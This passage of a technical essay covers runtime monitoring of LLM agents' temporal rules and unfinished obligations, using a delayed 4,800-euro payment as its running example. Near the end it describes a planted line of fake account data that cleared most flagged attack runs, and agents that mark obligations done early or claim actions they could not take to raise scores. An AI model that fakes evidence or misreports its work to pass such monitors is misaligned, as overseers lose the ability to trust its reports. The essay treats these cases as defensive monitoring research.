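A common way to build such a monitor is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. Some states are accepting, which means that the formula holds if the trace ends there. The monitor then labels each state according to what it can still reach:

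- An accepting state is permanently satisfied if it can reach only accepting states, and currently satisfied otherwise.
- A non-accepting state is permanently violated if it can reach no accepting state, and currently violated otherwise.

The automaton for the execution rule needs only two states: no payment is outstanding (currently satisfied), or at least one is (currently violated). Scheduling a payment moves the automaton to the second state, and executing it moves the automaton back. The monitor always reports the current status correctly, but it never gives a final verdict because neither state is permanent.

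Knowing the present state is still useful. If the verdict on Monday is "currently violated", the evaluator knows that a payment is outstanding. Under LTL3, the verdict would be unknown whether or not a payment was outstanding.

However, the provisional values depend on when the observation ends. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that switches on and off forever and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but RV-LTL gives "presumably false" whenever the observation ends while the light is off. The same can happen with a billing agent that schedules a payment every Monday for the bank to execute on Thursday. If an evaluator always scores on Monday evening, the rule that scheduled payments must be executed will be currently violated every week, even if the company pays every bill on time.

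De Giacomo and colleagues note that a verdict in LTLf becomes stable either when the events so far settle the rule or when the execution is over. In the second case, the verdict is reliable only if the execution really is over. If the evaluator declares the end at 16:12 on Monday, "currently violated" becomes "violated", even though the payment is still in the queue.

Suppose the company wants every nightly reminder to be followed by another. Any finite trace that contains a reminder has a last one, which no other reminder follows. Under the definitions of De Giacomo and colleagues, which consider only finite continuations, the rule is therefore permanently violated from the first reminder on. The original RV-LTL considers infinite continuations, so there the rule is only presumably false. LTLf can't express a duty that continues forever, so the company would have to add an end date or a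 condition such as "until somebody deletes the job".

The monitorability result covers only formulas built from simple true-or-false statements. Winkler and colleagues note that monitoring is undecidable if a formula also compares numbers between steps, such as an account balance with the previous balance. This means that no program can determine the correct value in every such case.

### How AgentLTL scores unfinished duties

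Before the agent executes a tool call, AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether any rule would then be permanently violated. It can do this only for rules that a finite trace can refute. It defers "eventually" rules to the end of the run, when it evaluates the whole trace with the finite operators and counts each rule as either satisfied or violated.

A procedure *P* in AgentLTL is a set of rules, each with a positive weight. The compliance score of a trace is:

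C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If the three billing rules each have a weight of 1, the agent's score at 16:15 on Monday is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Its score on Thursday, after the unlucky email and the successful payment, is also about 0.67. The score doesn't distinguish between a payment that isn't due yet, which lowers it on Monday, and an email that nobody can recall, which lowers it on Thursday.

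AgentLTL can apply a rule separately to each item in the trace, such as each payment number. This prevents one execution from counting for several scheduled payments, which the simple formula □(scheduled → ◇executed) allows. AgentLTL can also require one call within a certain number of steps of another. Such a limit can't express the payment's due date, because the agent makes no calls between Monday afternoon and Thursday morning, so there are no steps to count.

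Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without intervention, average compliance ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. The models mostly chose the right tools but called them in the wrong order.

In the next setting, AgentLTL blocked violating calls and warned the agent, but let a call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, for example from 0.789 to 0.961 for Gemma-4-31B, and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without intervention. In a stricter setting, AgentLTL ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models did worse than with no intervention. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as part of a training reward, which raised a small model's accuracy on the benchmark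 from 13.4% to 57.2%.

Compliance and correct answers often diverged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs with a compliance of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered correctly in only 43.3% with a compliance of 0.874. This supports scoring the procedure separately from the answer.

The experiments don't test how well the score handles delayed effects. All the tools were arithmetic functions that returned a number at once and changed nothing, so no effect could be pending when a run ended, and it was harmless to treat the end of the run as the end of the trace. Elkoussy and Perez list timing among the constraints their rules don't cover. They also warn that stopping an agent mid-transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state.

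### What counts as compliant in Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls as the model generates them. Its rules include "before" conditions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order, and "after" conditions, such as closing a file after opening it. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas true at once.

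A trace τ is compliant with a specification Ψ if the two are jointly satisfiable, meaning that at least one way of finishing the trace would obey all the rules. Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every continuation to obey the rules but found this too strict, since a bad continuation may never happen. Of the four values, Agent-C rejects only "permanently violated". An agent that has opened a file and not closed it is compliant because it could still close it.

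If the agent wants to stop, Agent-C adds an end marker that no tool call can follow to the trace and runs the solver again. If the rules hold, the run ends as "safe". If a duty is still open, the run ends as an "error", which Kamath and colleagues explain as a sign that some tool calls may be pending. Agent-C reports the unfinished duty, but nothing makes the agent go back to complete it. The theorem that whole runs comply with the specification covers only those that end as "safe".

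Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Agent-C raised policy conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These are strong results for rules that restrict a call at the moment the agent makes it. Both policies that the researchers discuss in detail are of this kind. One requires the agent to identify the customer first, and the other allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

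Agent-C offers much less assurance about what happens afterwards. An "after" rule can require a later tool call with particular arguments, but it can't refer to that call's output or to the system's state at that time. If a rule requires the agent to send a receipt after a payment, a call to the receipt tool satisfies it even if the call returns an error.

The bank's execution of the payment on Thursday isn't a tool call, so if the company's rule requires it, the billing agent's run will always end as an error, however well the agent does its work. If the rule requires only the scheduling call, the run can end as "safe" even if the bank account is empty. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools, but the queued payment, the nightly job and the refund webhook will all change it after Monday's run.

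## Carrying the unfinished part of a requirement forward

A verdict of "currently violated" shows that something is missing from the record, but not what. An evaluator can guess if there is only a single rule about payments. If a company checks 20 rules as one formula, the verdict doesn't show which rule is open or which event would close it. Progression identifies what is missing by rewriting the formula after each event to cover only what later events still have to satisfy. The formula left when the record stops, called the residual, describes what is outstanding.

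Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed the technique for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their planner built each plan one action at a time and used a temporal formula to describe good plans. In a toy world of stacked blocks, for example, a good plan never dismantles a tower that is already correct. After each action, the planner progressed the formula without rereading earlier actions, and it dropped the partial plan if the formula had become false.

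### The rewriting rules

Progression splits a formula into a part about the current event and a part about later events. In the table, *a*⁺ stands for the progression of *a* through the current event.

| Formula | After an ordinary event | If this event is the last |
|---|---|---|
| A plain fact *p* | True if *p* holds now, otherwise false | The same |
| *a* and *b* | *a*⁺ and *b*⁺ | The same |
| Next *a* | *a* | False |
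| *a* until *b* | *b*⁺, or both *a*⁺ and "*a* until *b*" | *b*⁺ |
| Eventually *a* | *a*⁺, or "eventually *a*" | *a*⁺ |
| Always *a* | *a*⁺, and "always *a*" | *a*⁺ |

"Next *a*" turns into *a* because the next event is about to become the current one. "Always *a*" requires *a* to hold now, and the whole requirement stays in force. "*a* until *b*" requires either that *b* holds now, or that *a* holds now and the formula carries over unchanged.

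Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a formula holds from the current event onwards exactly when its progression holds from the next event onwards. A monitor therefore needs to store only the latest formula, however long the trace is. It also simplifies the formula as it runs, for example by shortening "true and *a*" to "*a*" and "false and *a*" to "false".

The right-hand column comes from Winkler and colleagues, who add a marker called "last" that is true only at the final event of a trace. When "last" is true, "eventually executed" becomes false unless the execution happens at that event, because no later event can supply it. Bacchus and Kabanza needed no marker because they assumed that the agent is the only source of change, so the world stays in its final state forever once the plan is complete. That assumption is reasonable for stacked blocks, but all the billing agent's pending effects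 would violate it.

### From the residual to a verdict

The algorithm of Winkler and colleagues uses both columns of the table. For each event, it takes the following steps:

1. It progresses the current formula with the "last" marker, as if the trace ended at this event. The answer is true or false.
2. It progresses the same formula again without the marker, as if the trace went on. The result is the new residual.
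3. If step 1 gave "true", it looks for a continuation that would make the residual false. The rule is currently satisfied if one exists and permanently satisfied if none does.
4. If step 1 gave "false", it looks for a continuation that would make the residual true. The rule is currently violated if one exists and permanently violated if none does.

The search in steps 3 and 4 is a satisfiability test, which determines whether any sequence of events could make a formula true. Step 3 applies the test to the negation of the residual.

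The rule *R*, □(scheduled → ◇executed), requires the bank to eventually execute every scheduled payment. At 16:05 on Monday, the agent schedules the payment of 4,800 euros. The □ ("always") requires the part in brackets to hold now and *R* to remain in force. Since "scheduled" is true, the part in brackets reduces to ◇executed. The bank hasn't executed anything at this event, so ◇executed carries over, and the residual is "◇executed and *R*". If the trace ended here, ◇executed would be false, and so would *R*.

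| Event | If the trace ended here | Residual if it goes on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:05, payment scheduled | False | ◇executed ∧ *R* | Currently violated |
| Monday 16:07 to 16:12, the other four calls | False | ◇executed ∧ *R* | Currently violated |
| Tuesday and Wednesday, emails go out and the manager acts | False | ◇executed ∧ *R* | Currently violated |
| Thursday 09:00, bank executes the payment | True | *R* | Currently satisfied |

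Scoring the run adds no event to the record, so the residual at 16:15 is the one from 16:12:

◇executed ∧ □(scheduled → ◇executed)

This formula means that the bank must still execute a payment, and that the rule still applies to any payment scheduled later. The evaluator can store the formula with the Monday score and resume from it on Thursday, without the original trace. When the bank then executes the payment, ◇executed becomes true and only *R* is left. The verdict remains provisional because *R* still covers later payments. If the company had asked only for this one payment, the residual on Thursday would be "true", and the monitor could stop.

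The billing rule only ever produces these two residuals. They correspond to the two states of the rule's automaton.

This simple formula still lets one execution count for several payments. If the agent schedules a second payment on Tuesday, progression adds another ◇executed, which simplifies away because it repeats the first. Bacchus and Kabanza's version can avoid this with a "for all" operator, which progression expands into one requirement for each item. The residual on Tuesday would then be:

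◇executed(payment 1) ∧ ◇executed(payment 2) ∧ *R*

Here *R* is the version of the rule that names each payment, and executing payment 1 on Thursday removes only the first requirement. The algorithm of Winkler and colleagues works with a fixed set of facts and has no such operator, so a developer would need a separate rule for each payment number.

### Why rewriting alone can miss a violation

In the earlier example, the bank must execute an order but may not execute it after a cancellation. When a supervisor cancels the order on Tuesday, progression leaves three requirements: the bank eventually executes the order, the bank never executes it, and the ban on executing cancelled orders stays in force. The first two contradict each other, but the simple tidying rules don't detect this because neither is false by itself. The residual stays the same after each event and becomes "false" only if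 the bank executes the cancelled order.

The satisfiability test finds the contradiction on Tuesday, because no continuation can meet both requirements. Bacchus and Kabanza deliberately left out such a test because their planner had to examine a great many partial plans, and a complete test can take far longer than a rewriting step. For formulas without "for all", a rewriting step takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

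Amjad and colleagues prove that a finite record settles a rule as true or false exactly when progression leaves a formula that is true, or false, for every continuation. A monitor that relies on progression alone therefore reaches every available final verdict only if its simplifier can recognise all such formulas. In their example, "next *a*, or next not *a*" is true whatever happens, but a simplifier that works on one moment at a time can't detect this until another event arrives.

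### Progression compared with automata

An automaton-based monitor does most of its computation before the first event, when it builds a machine that can handle every possible trace. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, cite the potential size of this machine as the main drawback. It can grow doubly exponentially, in proportion to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length *n*. For *n* = 5, that is more than four billion. Progression needs no preparation and processes only the actual trace, but each step can double the length of the residual. Simplification usually prevents this, although Amjad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some formulas still grow exponentially.

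Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of formula-trace pairs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. One set had 4,471 pairs, based on formulas from a 2025 program synthesis competition and traces of 500 events. The other had 3,637 pairs from real business event logs. For these, the researchers extracted typical constraints from each log, joined them with "and", and monitored traces from the same log.

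Overall, progression handled about 18% more problems than automata, and a combined method handled about 30% more. The combined method starts with progression, builds the automaton in parallel and switches once the automaton is ready. On problems that both basic methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. All methods gave the same verdicts.

Progression had a larger advantage on the business logs, where it finished 97% of the pairs and automata finished 72%. The formulas in this set are also closer to what a company would want to check on an agent, since they combine many ordinary rules about the order of events. Progression took a median of 0.19 seconds for a whole trace, so its lower speed hardly matters for an agent that calls a language model at every step. An evaluator who scores thousands of runs against the same rules might still prefer an automaton, if one can be built, because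 it has to be built only once.

Whenever progression timed out and an automaton did not, the final verdict was permanent. These timeouts therefore involved settled rules, not the open ones that an unfinished run leaves behind. Winkler and colleagues suggest that proving no suitable continuation exists is harder for their solver than finding one.

Progression can also report a separate value for each rule in a long list, which is difficult with one large automaton. If the evaluator checks all three billing rules together on Monday, the monitor can show that only the execution rule is violated so far, and that rule's residual shows the missing event.

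Rules that compare numbers between events are harder to monitor. For the rule that a number must keep rising and also equal 2 at some point, progression substitutes each reading into the formula. After a reading of 3, the residual requires the next reading to exceed 3, all later readings to rise, and one of them to equal 2. The satisfiability test finds the contradiction here, but it may run forever on other rules of this kind, because monitoring them is undecidable in general. When the algorithm finishes, its answer is correct. Winkler and colleagues prove that it always finishes for some restricted classes, including rules that only compare fractions or decimals with each other or with fixed values.

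In their experiment with 36 arithmetic problems, progression solved 32 and the automaton method solved 19. On the problems that both solved, progression was always faster and took on average 28% of the automaton method's time. The researchers knew of no comprehensive benchmark, so they collected the problems from the literature, which makes the counts a rougher guide than those for ordinary formulas.

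### A language model for the labels, progression for the timing

Progression takes as input the facts that hold at each event. These are easy to identify if the bank sends a message with the status "executed", but much of what an agent reads and writes is free text. TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a labeler, which can be a language model. The labeler reads the agent's inputs and outputs and marks which facts are true at each step, and progression then updates the rules. TRAC reports one of the three LTL3 verdicts and lists the steps at which the residual changed. For the billing rule, that list would contain Monday at 16:05 and Thursday at 09:00.

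TRAC has no satisfiability test, so it would miss the contradiction after Tuesday's cancellation. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite an argument that such cases are rare in real specifications. They may be less rare than that argument implies, since both requirements in the cancellation example are ordinary business rules.

The researchers tested TRAC on records of agents in three simulated settings (delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and doing a science task). One of the cooking rules allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. Once the agent takes the knife, progression leaves a requirement to cut within four steps. Each step without a cut reduces the number of steps left by one, and after the fourth the residual is "false".

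TRAC was compared with language-model judges, which read the whole record and the rules in ordinary language and listed the violations. TRAC had the highest F1 scores throughout. F1 combines the share of reported violations that are correct with the share of actual violations found. Even with a labeler as small as Qwen-7B, TRAC outscored the largest judges. Giving the judges a correct list of the facts at every step didn't reliably help them, so their main difficulty was reasoning about time.

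Two features of the comparison favoured TRAC. The correct answers came from running TRAC with perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labelling errors. It also received its rules as formulas, which the researchers had translated by hand for two of the three settings. A company that mistranslated a rule would get confident answers about the wrong rule.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the distance between two events. Alamdari and colleagues generated records of unrelated observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether event A occurred and event B came at some point after it. Because the content was random, the models could not guess B from A, as they might guess a payment from an invoice. Half of the records satisfied the rule. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps.

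- On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps and fell almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate.
- On a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also lost accuracy as the gap grew, and the smaller ones fell to chance.
- More rules at once, or more facts per step, had similar effects. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding the formula, didn't reliably help.

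The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may handle longer gaps. Progression avoids the problem because ◇executed stays in the residual unchanged, whether 10 or 10,000 events separate the scheduling from the execution.

TRAC's final verdicts are certain to be correct only if every label is. Labeling accuracy was at least 98% in the science setting and 87% to 99% in the cooking setting, but only 77% to 79% in the truck setting. A single error can have a lasting effect. If the labeler reads "payment scheduled successfully" and marks the payment as executed, progression removes ◇executed from the residual, and no event on Thursday will restore it. If the labeler instead misses the bank's confirmation on Thursday, the payment will appear outstanding until the bank executes another one.

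### Predicting violations a few steps ahead

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, progresses the rules through each one and uses the share with a violation as an estimate of the risk. In the experiments it looked three steps ahead. If the risk exceeded a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

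- It generated five candidate outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It translated the residual into ordinary language and added it to the agent's prompt.
- It replaced the output with one from a copy of the model that had instructions only to obey the rules.

Every combination of model and setting had fewer violations with at least one of these methods, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. No method was best everywhere. The second method is especially relevant to unfinished work because it turns the residual into an instruction. A later run of the billing agent could start with a note that the bank has not yet executed the 4,800-euro payment.

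The predictor itself would help little with that payment. It samples what the agent might do next, and what the bank does on Thursday isn't part of the agent's output. Also, no finite continuation can violate a rule that only requires something to happen eventually, so the estimated risk would be zero even if the account were empty. The method suits rules that the agent can break within a few steps, such as the one about the knife.

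### What a residual leaves out

The residual ◇executed doesn't depend on the account balance. If the company spends its last 4,800 euros on another invoice on Tuesday, the residual stays the same. It also still passes the satisfiability test, because the bank executing the payment remains logically possible. Bacchus and Kabanza point out that progression can't determine whether an "eventually" requirement will be met, and that an early action may use up a resource that a later one needs.

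Bacchus and Kabanza's remedy is to add a rule against the conditions that would make success impossible. The company could require that its balance never fall below the total of its scheduled payments. A monitor would then report a violation on Tuesday, two days before the transfer fails. If the company's accounting system supplies both figures, the rule only compares two numbers, and Winkler and colleagues' algorithm will always finish. But somebody has to foresee the problem and write the rule. A similar rule for a closed supplier account or a bank outage would also need other data.

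A residual also doesn't assign responsibility. ◇executed refers to an event, not to whoever or whatever has to bring it about. While the transfer is in the queue, the bank's system has to act. If the transfer fails, the agent, the accounts department or the supplier may have to do something, and two of them may act at once and pay twice. The formula is the same in all these cases, and it is still the same a year later unless the rule includes a deadline.

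Finally, the agent's trace will never show that the payment was executed, so the monitor needs another source for that fact. Somebody has to connect the monitor to the bank's records and decide whether "executed" means the debit from the company's account or the credit to the supplier's.

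## Recording pending obligations as events

Progression leaves what Winkler and colleagues call the "remaining obligation" after each event, but only for rules that somebody wrote in advance. The formula also doesn't include the person responsible or the evidence that would settle the obligation. A developer can instead record the obligation itself. The agent's software adds one entry when a call creates an obligation and another when the obligation ends, so an evaluator at 16:15 on Monday can list the obligations still open.

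Only the first of these entries fits in the trace, because the obligation is still pending when the run ends. The closing entry has to go in a log that stays open after the run and accepts reports from other systems.

### The life cycle of an obligation

Research on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs deal with one another, has long tracked duties as objects whose state changes. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, write a commitment as C(x, y, p), meaning that the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about p. The event calculus is a logic in which events start and end facts that hold over time. In their car rental example, signing the contract starts the fact "the commitment to pay is active". A payment ends that fact and starts "the commitment is satisfied". The monitor automatically derives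 each state from the events.

Adapted to the billing agent, the life cycle has six stages:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Created | Monday 16:05: the agent schedules the payment |
| Discharged | Thursday 09:00: the bank executes it |
| Violated | Friday ends and the bank has not executed it |
| Cancelled | Tuesday: a supervisor withdraws the order |
| Transferred | Tuesday: the treasury team takes over responsibility from the accounts department |
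| Expired | A refund webhook with a 30-day limit ends without a dispute, so nobody ever owes a refund |

Chesani and colleagues separate cancellation from violation because cancellation is something a person does, while violation results from a failure to act. They treat release as another separate operation, in which the creditor lets the debtor off, as when a supplier waives an invoice. Expiry applies only to conditional commitments, such as "if a customer files a dispute, the company will issue a refund". If the condition occurs in time, an ordinary commitment replaces the conditional one.

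A transfer ends the old commitment and creates a new one with a different debtor or creditor. In this model the original debtor is no longer responsible after a transfer, although that rule can be changed. A company should decide deliberately whether the original debtor stays responsible, because otherwise two departments may each think the other is watching a payment.

Closing one obligation can open another. In one example, a driver who contests a fine no longer has to pay it but must supply evidence within five days. In the car rental example, the agency replaces a broken car three days late and then owes the customer 60 dollars. Similarly, if the supervisor withdraws the payment order, the log needs a new entry for the obligation to settle the invoice some other way.

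The model detects a missed deadline only when some later event arrives. The rental agency owed the replacement car by day 15, but the next recorded event is on day 18, so the model doesn't detect the missed deadline until then. Chesani and colleagues suggest adding an "alarm" event just after each deadline. The billing company needs these alarms too, since a bank that never executes the payment may also never send a message.

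Second, in the model, events from before the commitment began don't count towards fulfilling it. This follows a distinction from Governatori and Rotolo, who work on the logic of duties. An obligation is "preemptive" if an earlier event can satisfy it and "non-preemptive" if it needs a new one. If the accounts department had already paid the supplier's invoice by hand on Monday morning, a non-preemptive duty to pay it, created at 16:05, would require a second payment.

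### Obligations in computer security

Security researchers developed similar ideas for a different reason. Ordinary access control decides who may use data or services now, but the owner may also care what happens afterwards. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006), in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, define obligations as actions someone must take later in return for privileges now. They base their definition of a secure state on accountability, which means roughly that everyone who acts diligently will have the permissions they need to meet their obligations. The company would break this condition if it made its accounts department responsible for the payment and then removed the department's access to the bank.

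Because a system often can't force people to meet their obligations, Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2008), in *Assigning responsibility for failed obligations*, study how to determine afterwards who was at fault. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2007), in *Obligations and their Interaction with Programs*, model obligations as objects with state, which a program can monitor as it runs. Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues (2007) used runtime verification techniques to build an obligation monitor.

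### A record for the scheduled payment

Suppose the billing agent has placed its order directly with the bank, which gave it the number P-208. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | OB-17, linked to bank order P-208 |
| Creating call | "Schedule payment", Monday 16:05 |
| Responsible party | Accounts department |
| Due time | Friday, end of the business day |
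| Discharging event | The bank executes order P-208 for 4,800 euros |
| Source of evidence | The bank's answer to a status query about P-208 |
| Cancellation handle | The bank's cancel function with the number P-208, usable until close of business on Wednesday |

The responsible party is somebody at the company, who has to add money or arrange another payment if the account is empty. The agent can't do this because its run is over by Thursday, and the bank only carries out the order. Setting the deadline on Friday gives the responsible person a day to react. Only the effect event discharges the obligation, so the agent can't meet it merely by making the call.

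A log like this lists only what somebody owes, so it would omit the nightly reminders and the refund webhook. The company can include them by creating a duty for each, such as "review or delete the reminder job by 31 January". This also sets a deadline for somebody to review an effect that has no end date.

### Matching Thursday's execution to Monday's call

If the company had also scheduled a payment of 4,800 euros to the same supplier for last month's invoice, and the bank executed it on Wednesday, a monitor that compares only the recipient and the amount would mark OB-17 as discharged. If Thursday's transfer then failed, the log would show no open obligation, although the supplier would still be owed 4,800 euros. A monitor can avoid this error by matching on the number P-208, which appears in both the bank's reply on Monday and its report on Thursday.

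The car rental example has this weakness. Chesani and colleagues count any payment of the right amount, whoever makes it. This is partly intentional, since it allows a customer's secretary to pay for him. But if two customers each owed 500 dollars, a single payment would discharge both commitments. The researchers left out contract numbers to keep the example simple and note that the numbers would be easy to add.

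A vague description can also undermine a verdict that looked final. In another of their examples, a husband owes his wife some unspecified food for dinner. He buys pizza and later chicken. The logic allows three answers: he owed pizza and has delivered it, he owed chicken and delivered it later, or he owed something else and hasn't delivered it. If a monitor reported success after the pizza, it would have to add to that answer after the chicken. Chesani and colleagues hold that a live monitor should never have to revise what it has already reported.

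The record needs separate numbers for the duty and the order. If the bank rejects order P-208 and the accounts department submits a new one, P-215, the duty is still OB-17. Someone has to add P-215 to the record. Otherwise the new order won't match anything there, and OB-17 will appear violated even though the second attempt succeeded.

### Evidence that an obligation has ended

The easiest design lets the agent close its own obligations, but this can fail immediately. The billing agent receives the reply "payment scheduled successfully" at 16:05 and marks OB-17 as discharged, so nobody checks the payment on Thursday. Tang and colleagues' chatbots sometimes reported completing actions they had no means of doing. If an evaluator also deducts points for open obligations, an agent can raise its score by closing them early.

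Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations*, examine the case in which the party that must check a duty can't see whether the other side has done it. In their example, government agency A gives agency B a citizen's data on condition that B deletes it within 90 days. A can't observe the deletion, so the researchers replace the condition with steps that A can observe:

1. Before receiving the data, B agrees to an audit and to a penalty if it breaks the condition.
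2. After 90 days, A decides whether to investigate. If so, it asks an independent auditor.
3. The auditor reports within a day whether B has deleted the data.
4. If B hasn't, A applies the penalty.

Hilty and colleagues call this pulling evidence. Alternatively, B can have a duty to push evidence, for example by sending A the results of an audit by a trusted third party. The replacement is usually weaker than the original condition. A will penalise every violation only if it investigates each time one occurs. If A checks at random, the result depends on whether the threat of a penalty deters B.

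The billing company can likewise query the bank on Friday or ask it to send a notice after each execution. Notices take less work, but if none arrives, the transfer may have failed or the notice may have got lost, whereas a query on Friday shows whether the transfer went through.

The evidence must also be hard to fake. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a rule that flags a transfer if the recipient has never appeared in the account data. Planting a single line, formatted like account data, that named the attacker as a known recipient cleared 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged. When the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent had really made, the planted line cleared none, and the rule still caught as many attacks as before. An email containing the words "P-208 executed" could falsely clear an obligation in the log in the same way. The log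 should therefore accept only the bank's answer to an actual query, though this also fails if an attacker controls the system that answers.

### Keeping the record outside the model

If an agent has to act on its open obligations, someone must decide how to present them to it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared four ways to do this. Their agents worked through simulated procurement projects, with steps such as requesting offers, selecting a vendor and placing an order. Some steps had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, asked for others too early and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to do each requested step exactly once, unless the user clearly ordered a repeat.

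The agents received the state of the project in one of these forms:

- **Transcript:** only the original plan and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** also an accurate list of every step's status, updated each turn.
- **Directives:** an instruction each turn, such as "already done", from a program that tracks the steps outside the model.
- **Enforcement:** the same instruction, and the program also rejects actions that contradict its record.

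For the last two, a step counts as done only if a receipt has the step's code and a work order number that is new for each request. The agent's statement that it has finished a step has no effect. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistake in any turn. The table gives the success rate on ten-step projects, with each figure based on 128 episodes.

| Form | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
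|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Checklist | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Directives | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The checklist did not reliably prevent repeated steps. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished insurance step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The checklist showed the step as done, and the agent noted this in its reply but then repeated the step anyway. For the billing agent, the same mistake would mean paying the supplier twice.

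Zhang and colleagues also let Qwen3-235B keep its own list, without checking what it wrote. It succeeded in 70% of the ten-step episodes with this list, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. Writing the record may therefore influence a model more than reading it. However, the agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes, and it did worse than with directives. A reasonable design would let the agent write down its obligations but would close them only on outside evidence.

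Stronger models need less help. With only the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 episodes when the plan stated that each step happens only once, and in 16 when the plan omitted that sentence.

Enforcement also makes errors in the record more harmful. Randomly corrupting the program's record lowered success from 0.98 to 0.72 with about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 0.41 with about 1.9. A single step wrongly marked as done always ruined the episode. Rewording the user's requests led the program to link about 2% of them to the wrong step or to none, and success under enforcement fell from 1.00 to 0.78 in the episodes compared.

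Results on outside benchmarks were mixed. Enforcing an airline's rules on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks, raised Qwen3-235B's success from 0.39 to 0.54 but did not help Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the rules. On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from free text when a planned action is due. Simply showing Qwen3-235B the record worked best on this benchmark, and one form of enforcement reduced Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 to 0.55 because the program blocked many actions that were due.

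The study supports keeping the record outside the model when a receipt can settle each entry. It doesn't cover obligations that expire or that last beyond one session. In the study, receipts arrive as soon as the agent acts, but the receipt for the 4,800 euros arrives on Thursday. A program that only blocks actions can't make anyone perform a missing one, so someone still has to act on any obligations left open after the run.

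### What traces record today

Existing benchmark traces lack most of the information an obligation record needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed three public collections through MonPoly, which checks event logs against temporal rules that can refer to data and time limits. AgentDojo contains attacks hidden in the data an agent reads. STAC consists of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. R-Judge contains agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

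The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or controlling devices or settings.

| Collection | Harmful runs that the rules flagged | Harmless runs that the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs with GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | The collection has none |
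| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

Most of the false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In its banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. A simple keyword search would have done equally well. The rules detected few of the unsafe records in R-Judge because many of them involve harmful text rather than a forbidden sequence of actions.

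The three collections preserve the order of calls, but they have no real timestamps, structured information about the system's state, or labels showing whether an action is reversible. An evaluator can see that a payment call came before an email call, but not whether a minute or a week lay between them. The rules also put "schedule transaction" in the same category as paying, so they treat the billing agent's call on Monday as if the money had already moved.

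To fill the gaps, the researchers propose recording twelve fields for each event. Six describe the event itself: a timestamp, the actor, the tool, the type of action, and the object and recipient it affects. The other six hold the source of the data, an ID for the approval and one for the session, the system's state before and after the event, and a trust domain, which separates trusted from untrusted data. These would help with delayed effects. The two state fields could show a payment going from "none" to "scheduled" on Monday and from "scheduled" to "executed" on Thursday. But the schema describes events that have happened, and it has no place for most of what the obligation record contains:

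| Obligation record | Closest match among the twelve fields |
|---|---|
| Identifier | None; the two ID fields identify an approval and a session |
| Creating call | Timestamp, tool and action describe the call, but nothing links a later event to it |
| Responsible party | None; the actor is whoever performed the event |
| Due time | None; the timestamp shows when the event happened |
| Discharging event | None |
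| Source of evidence | Source and trust domain |
| Cancellation handle | None |

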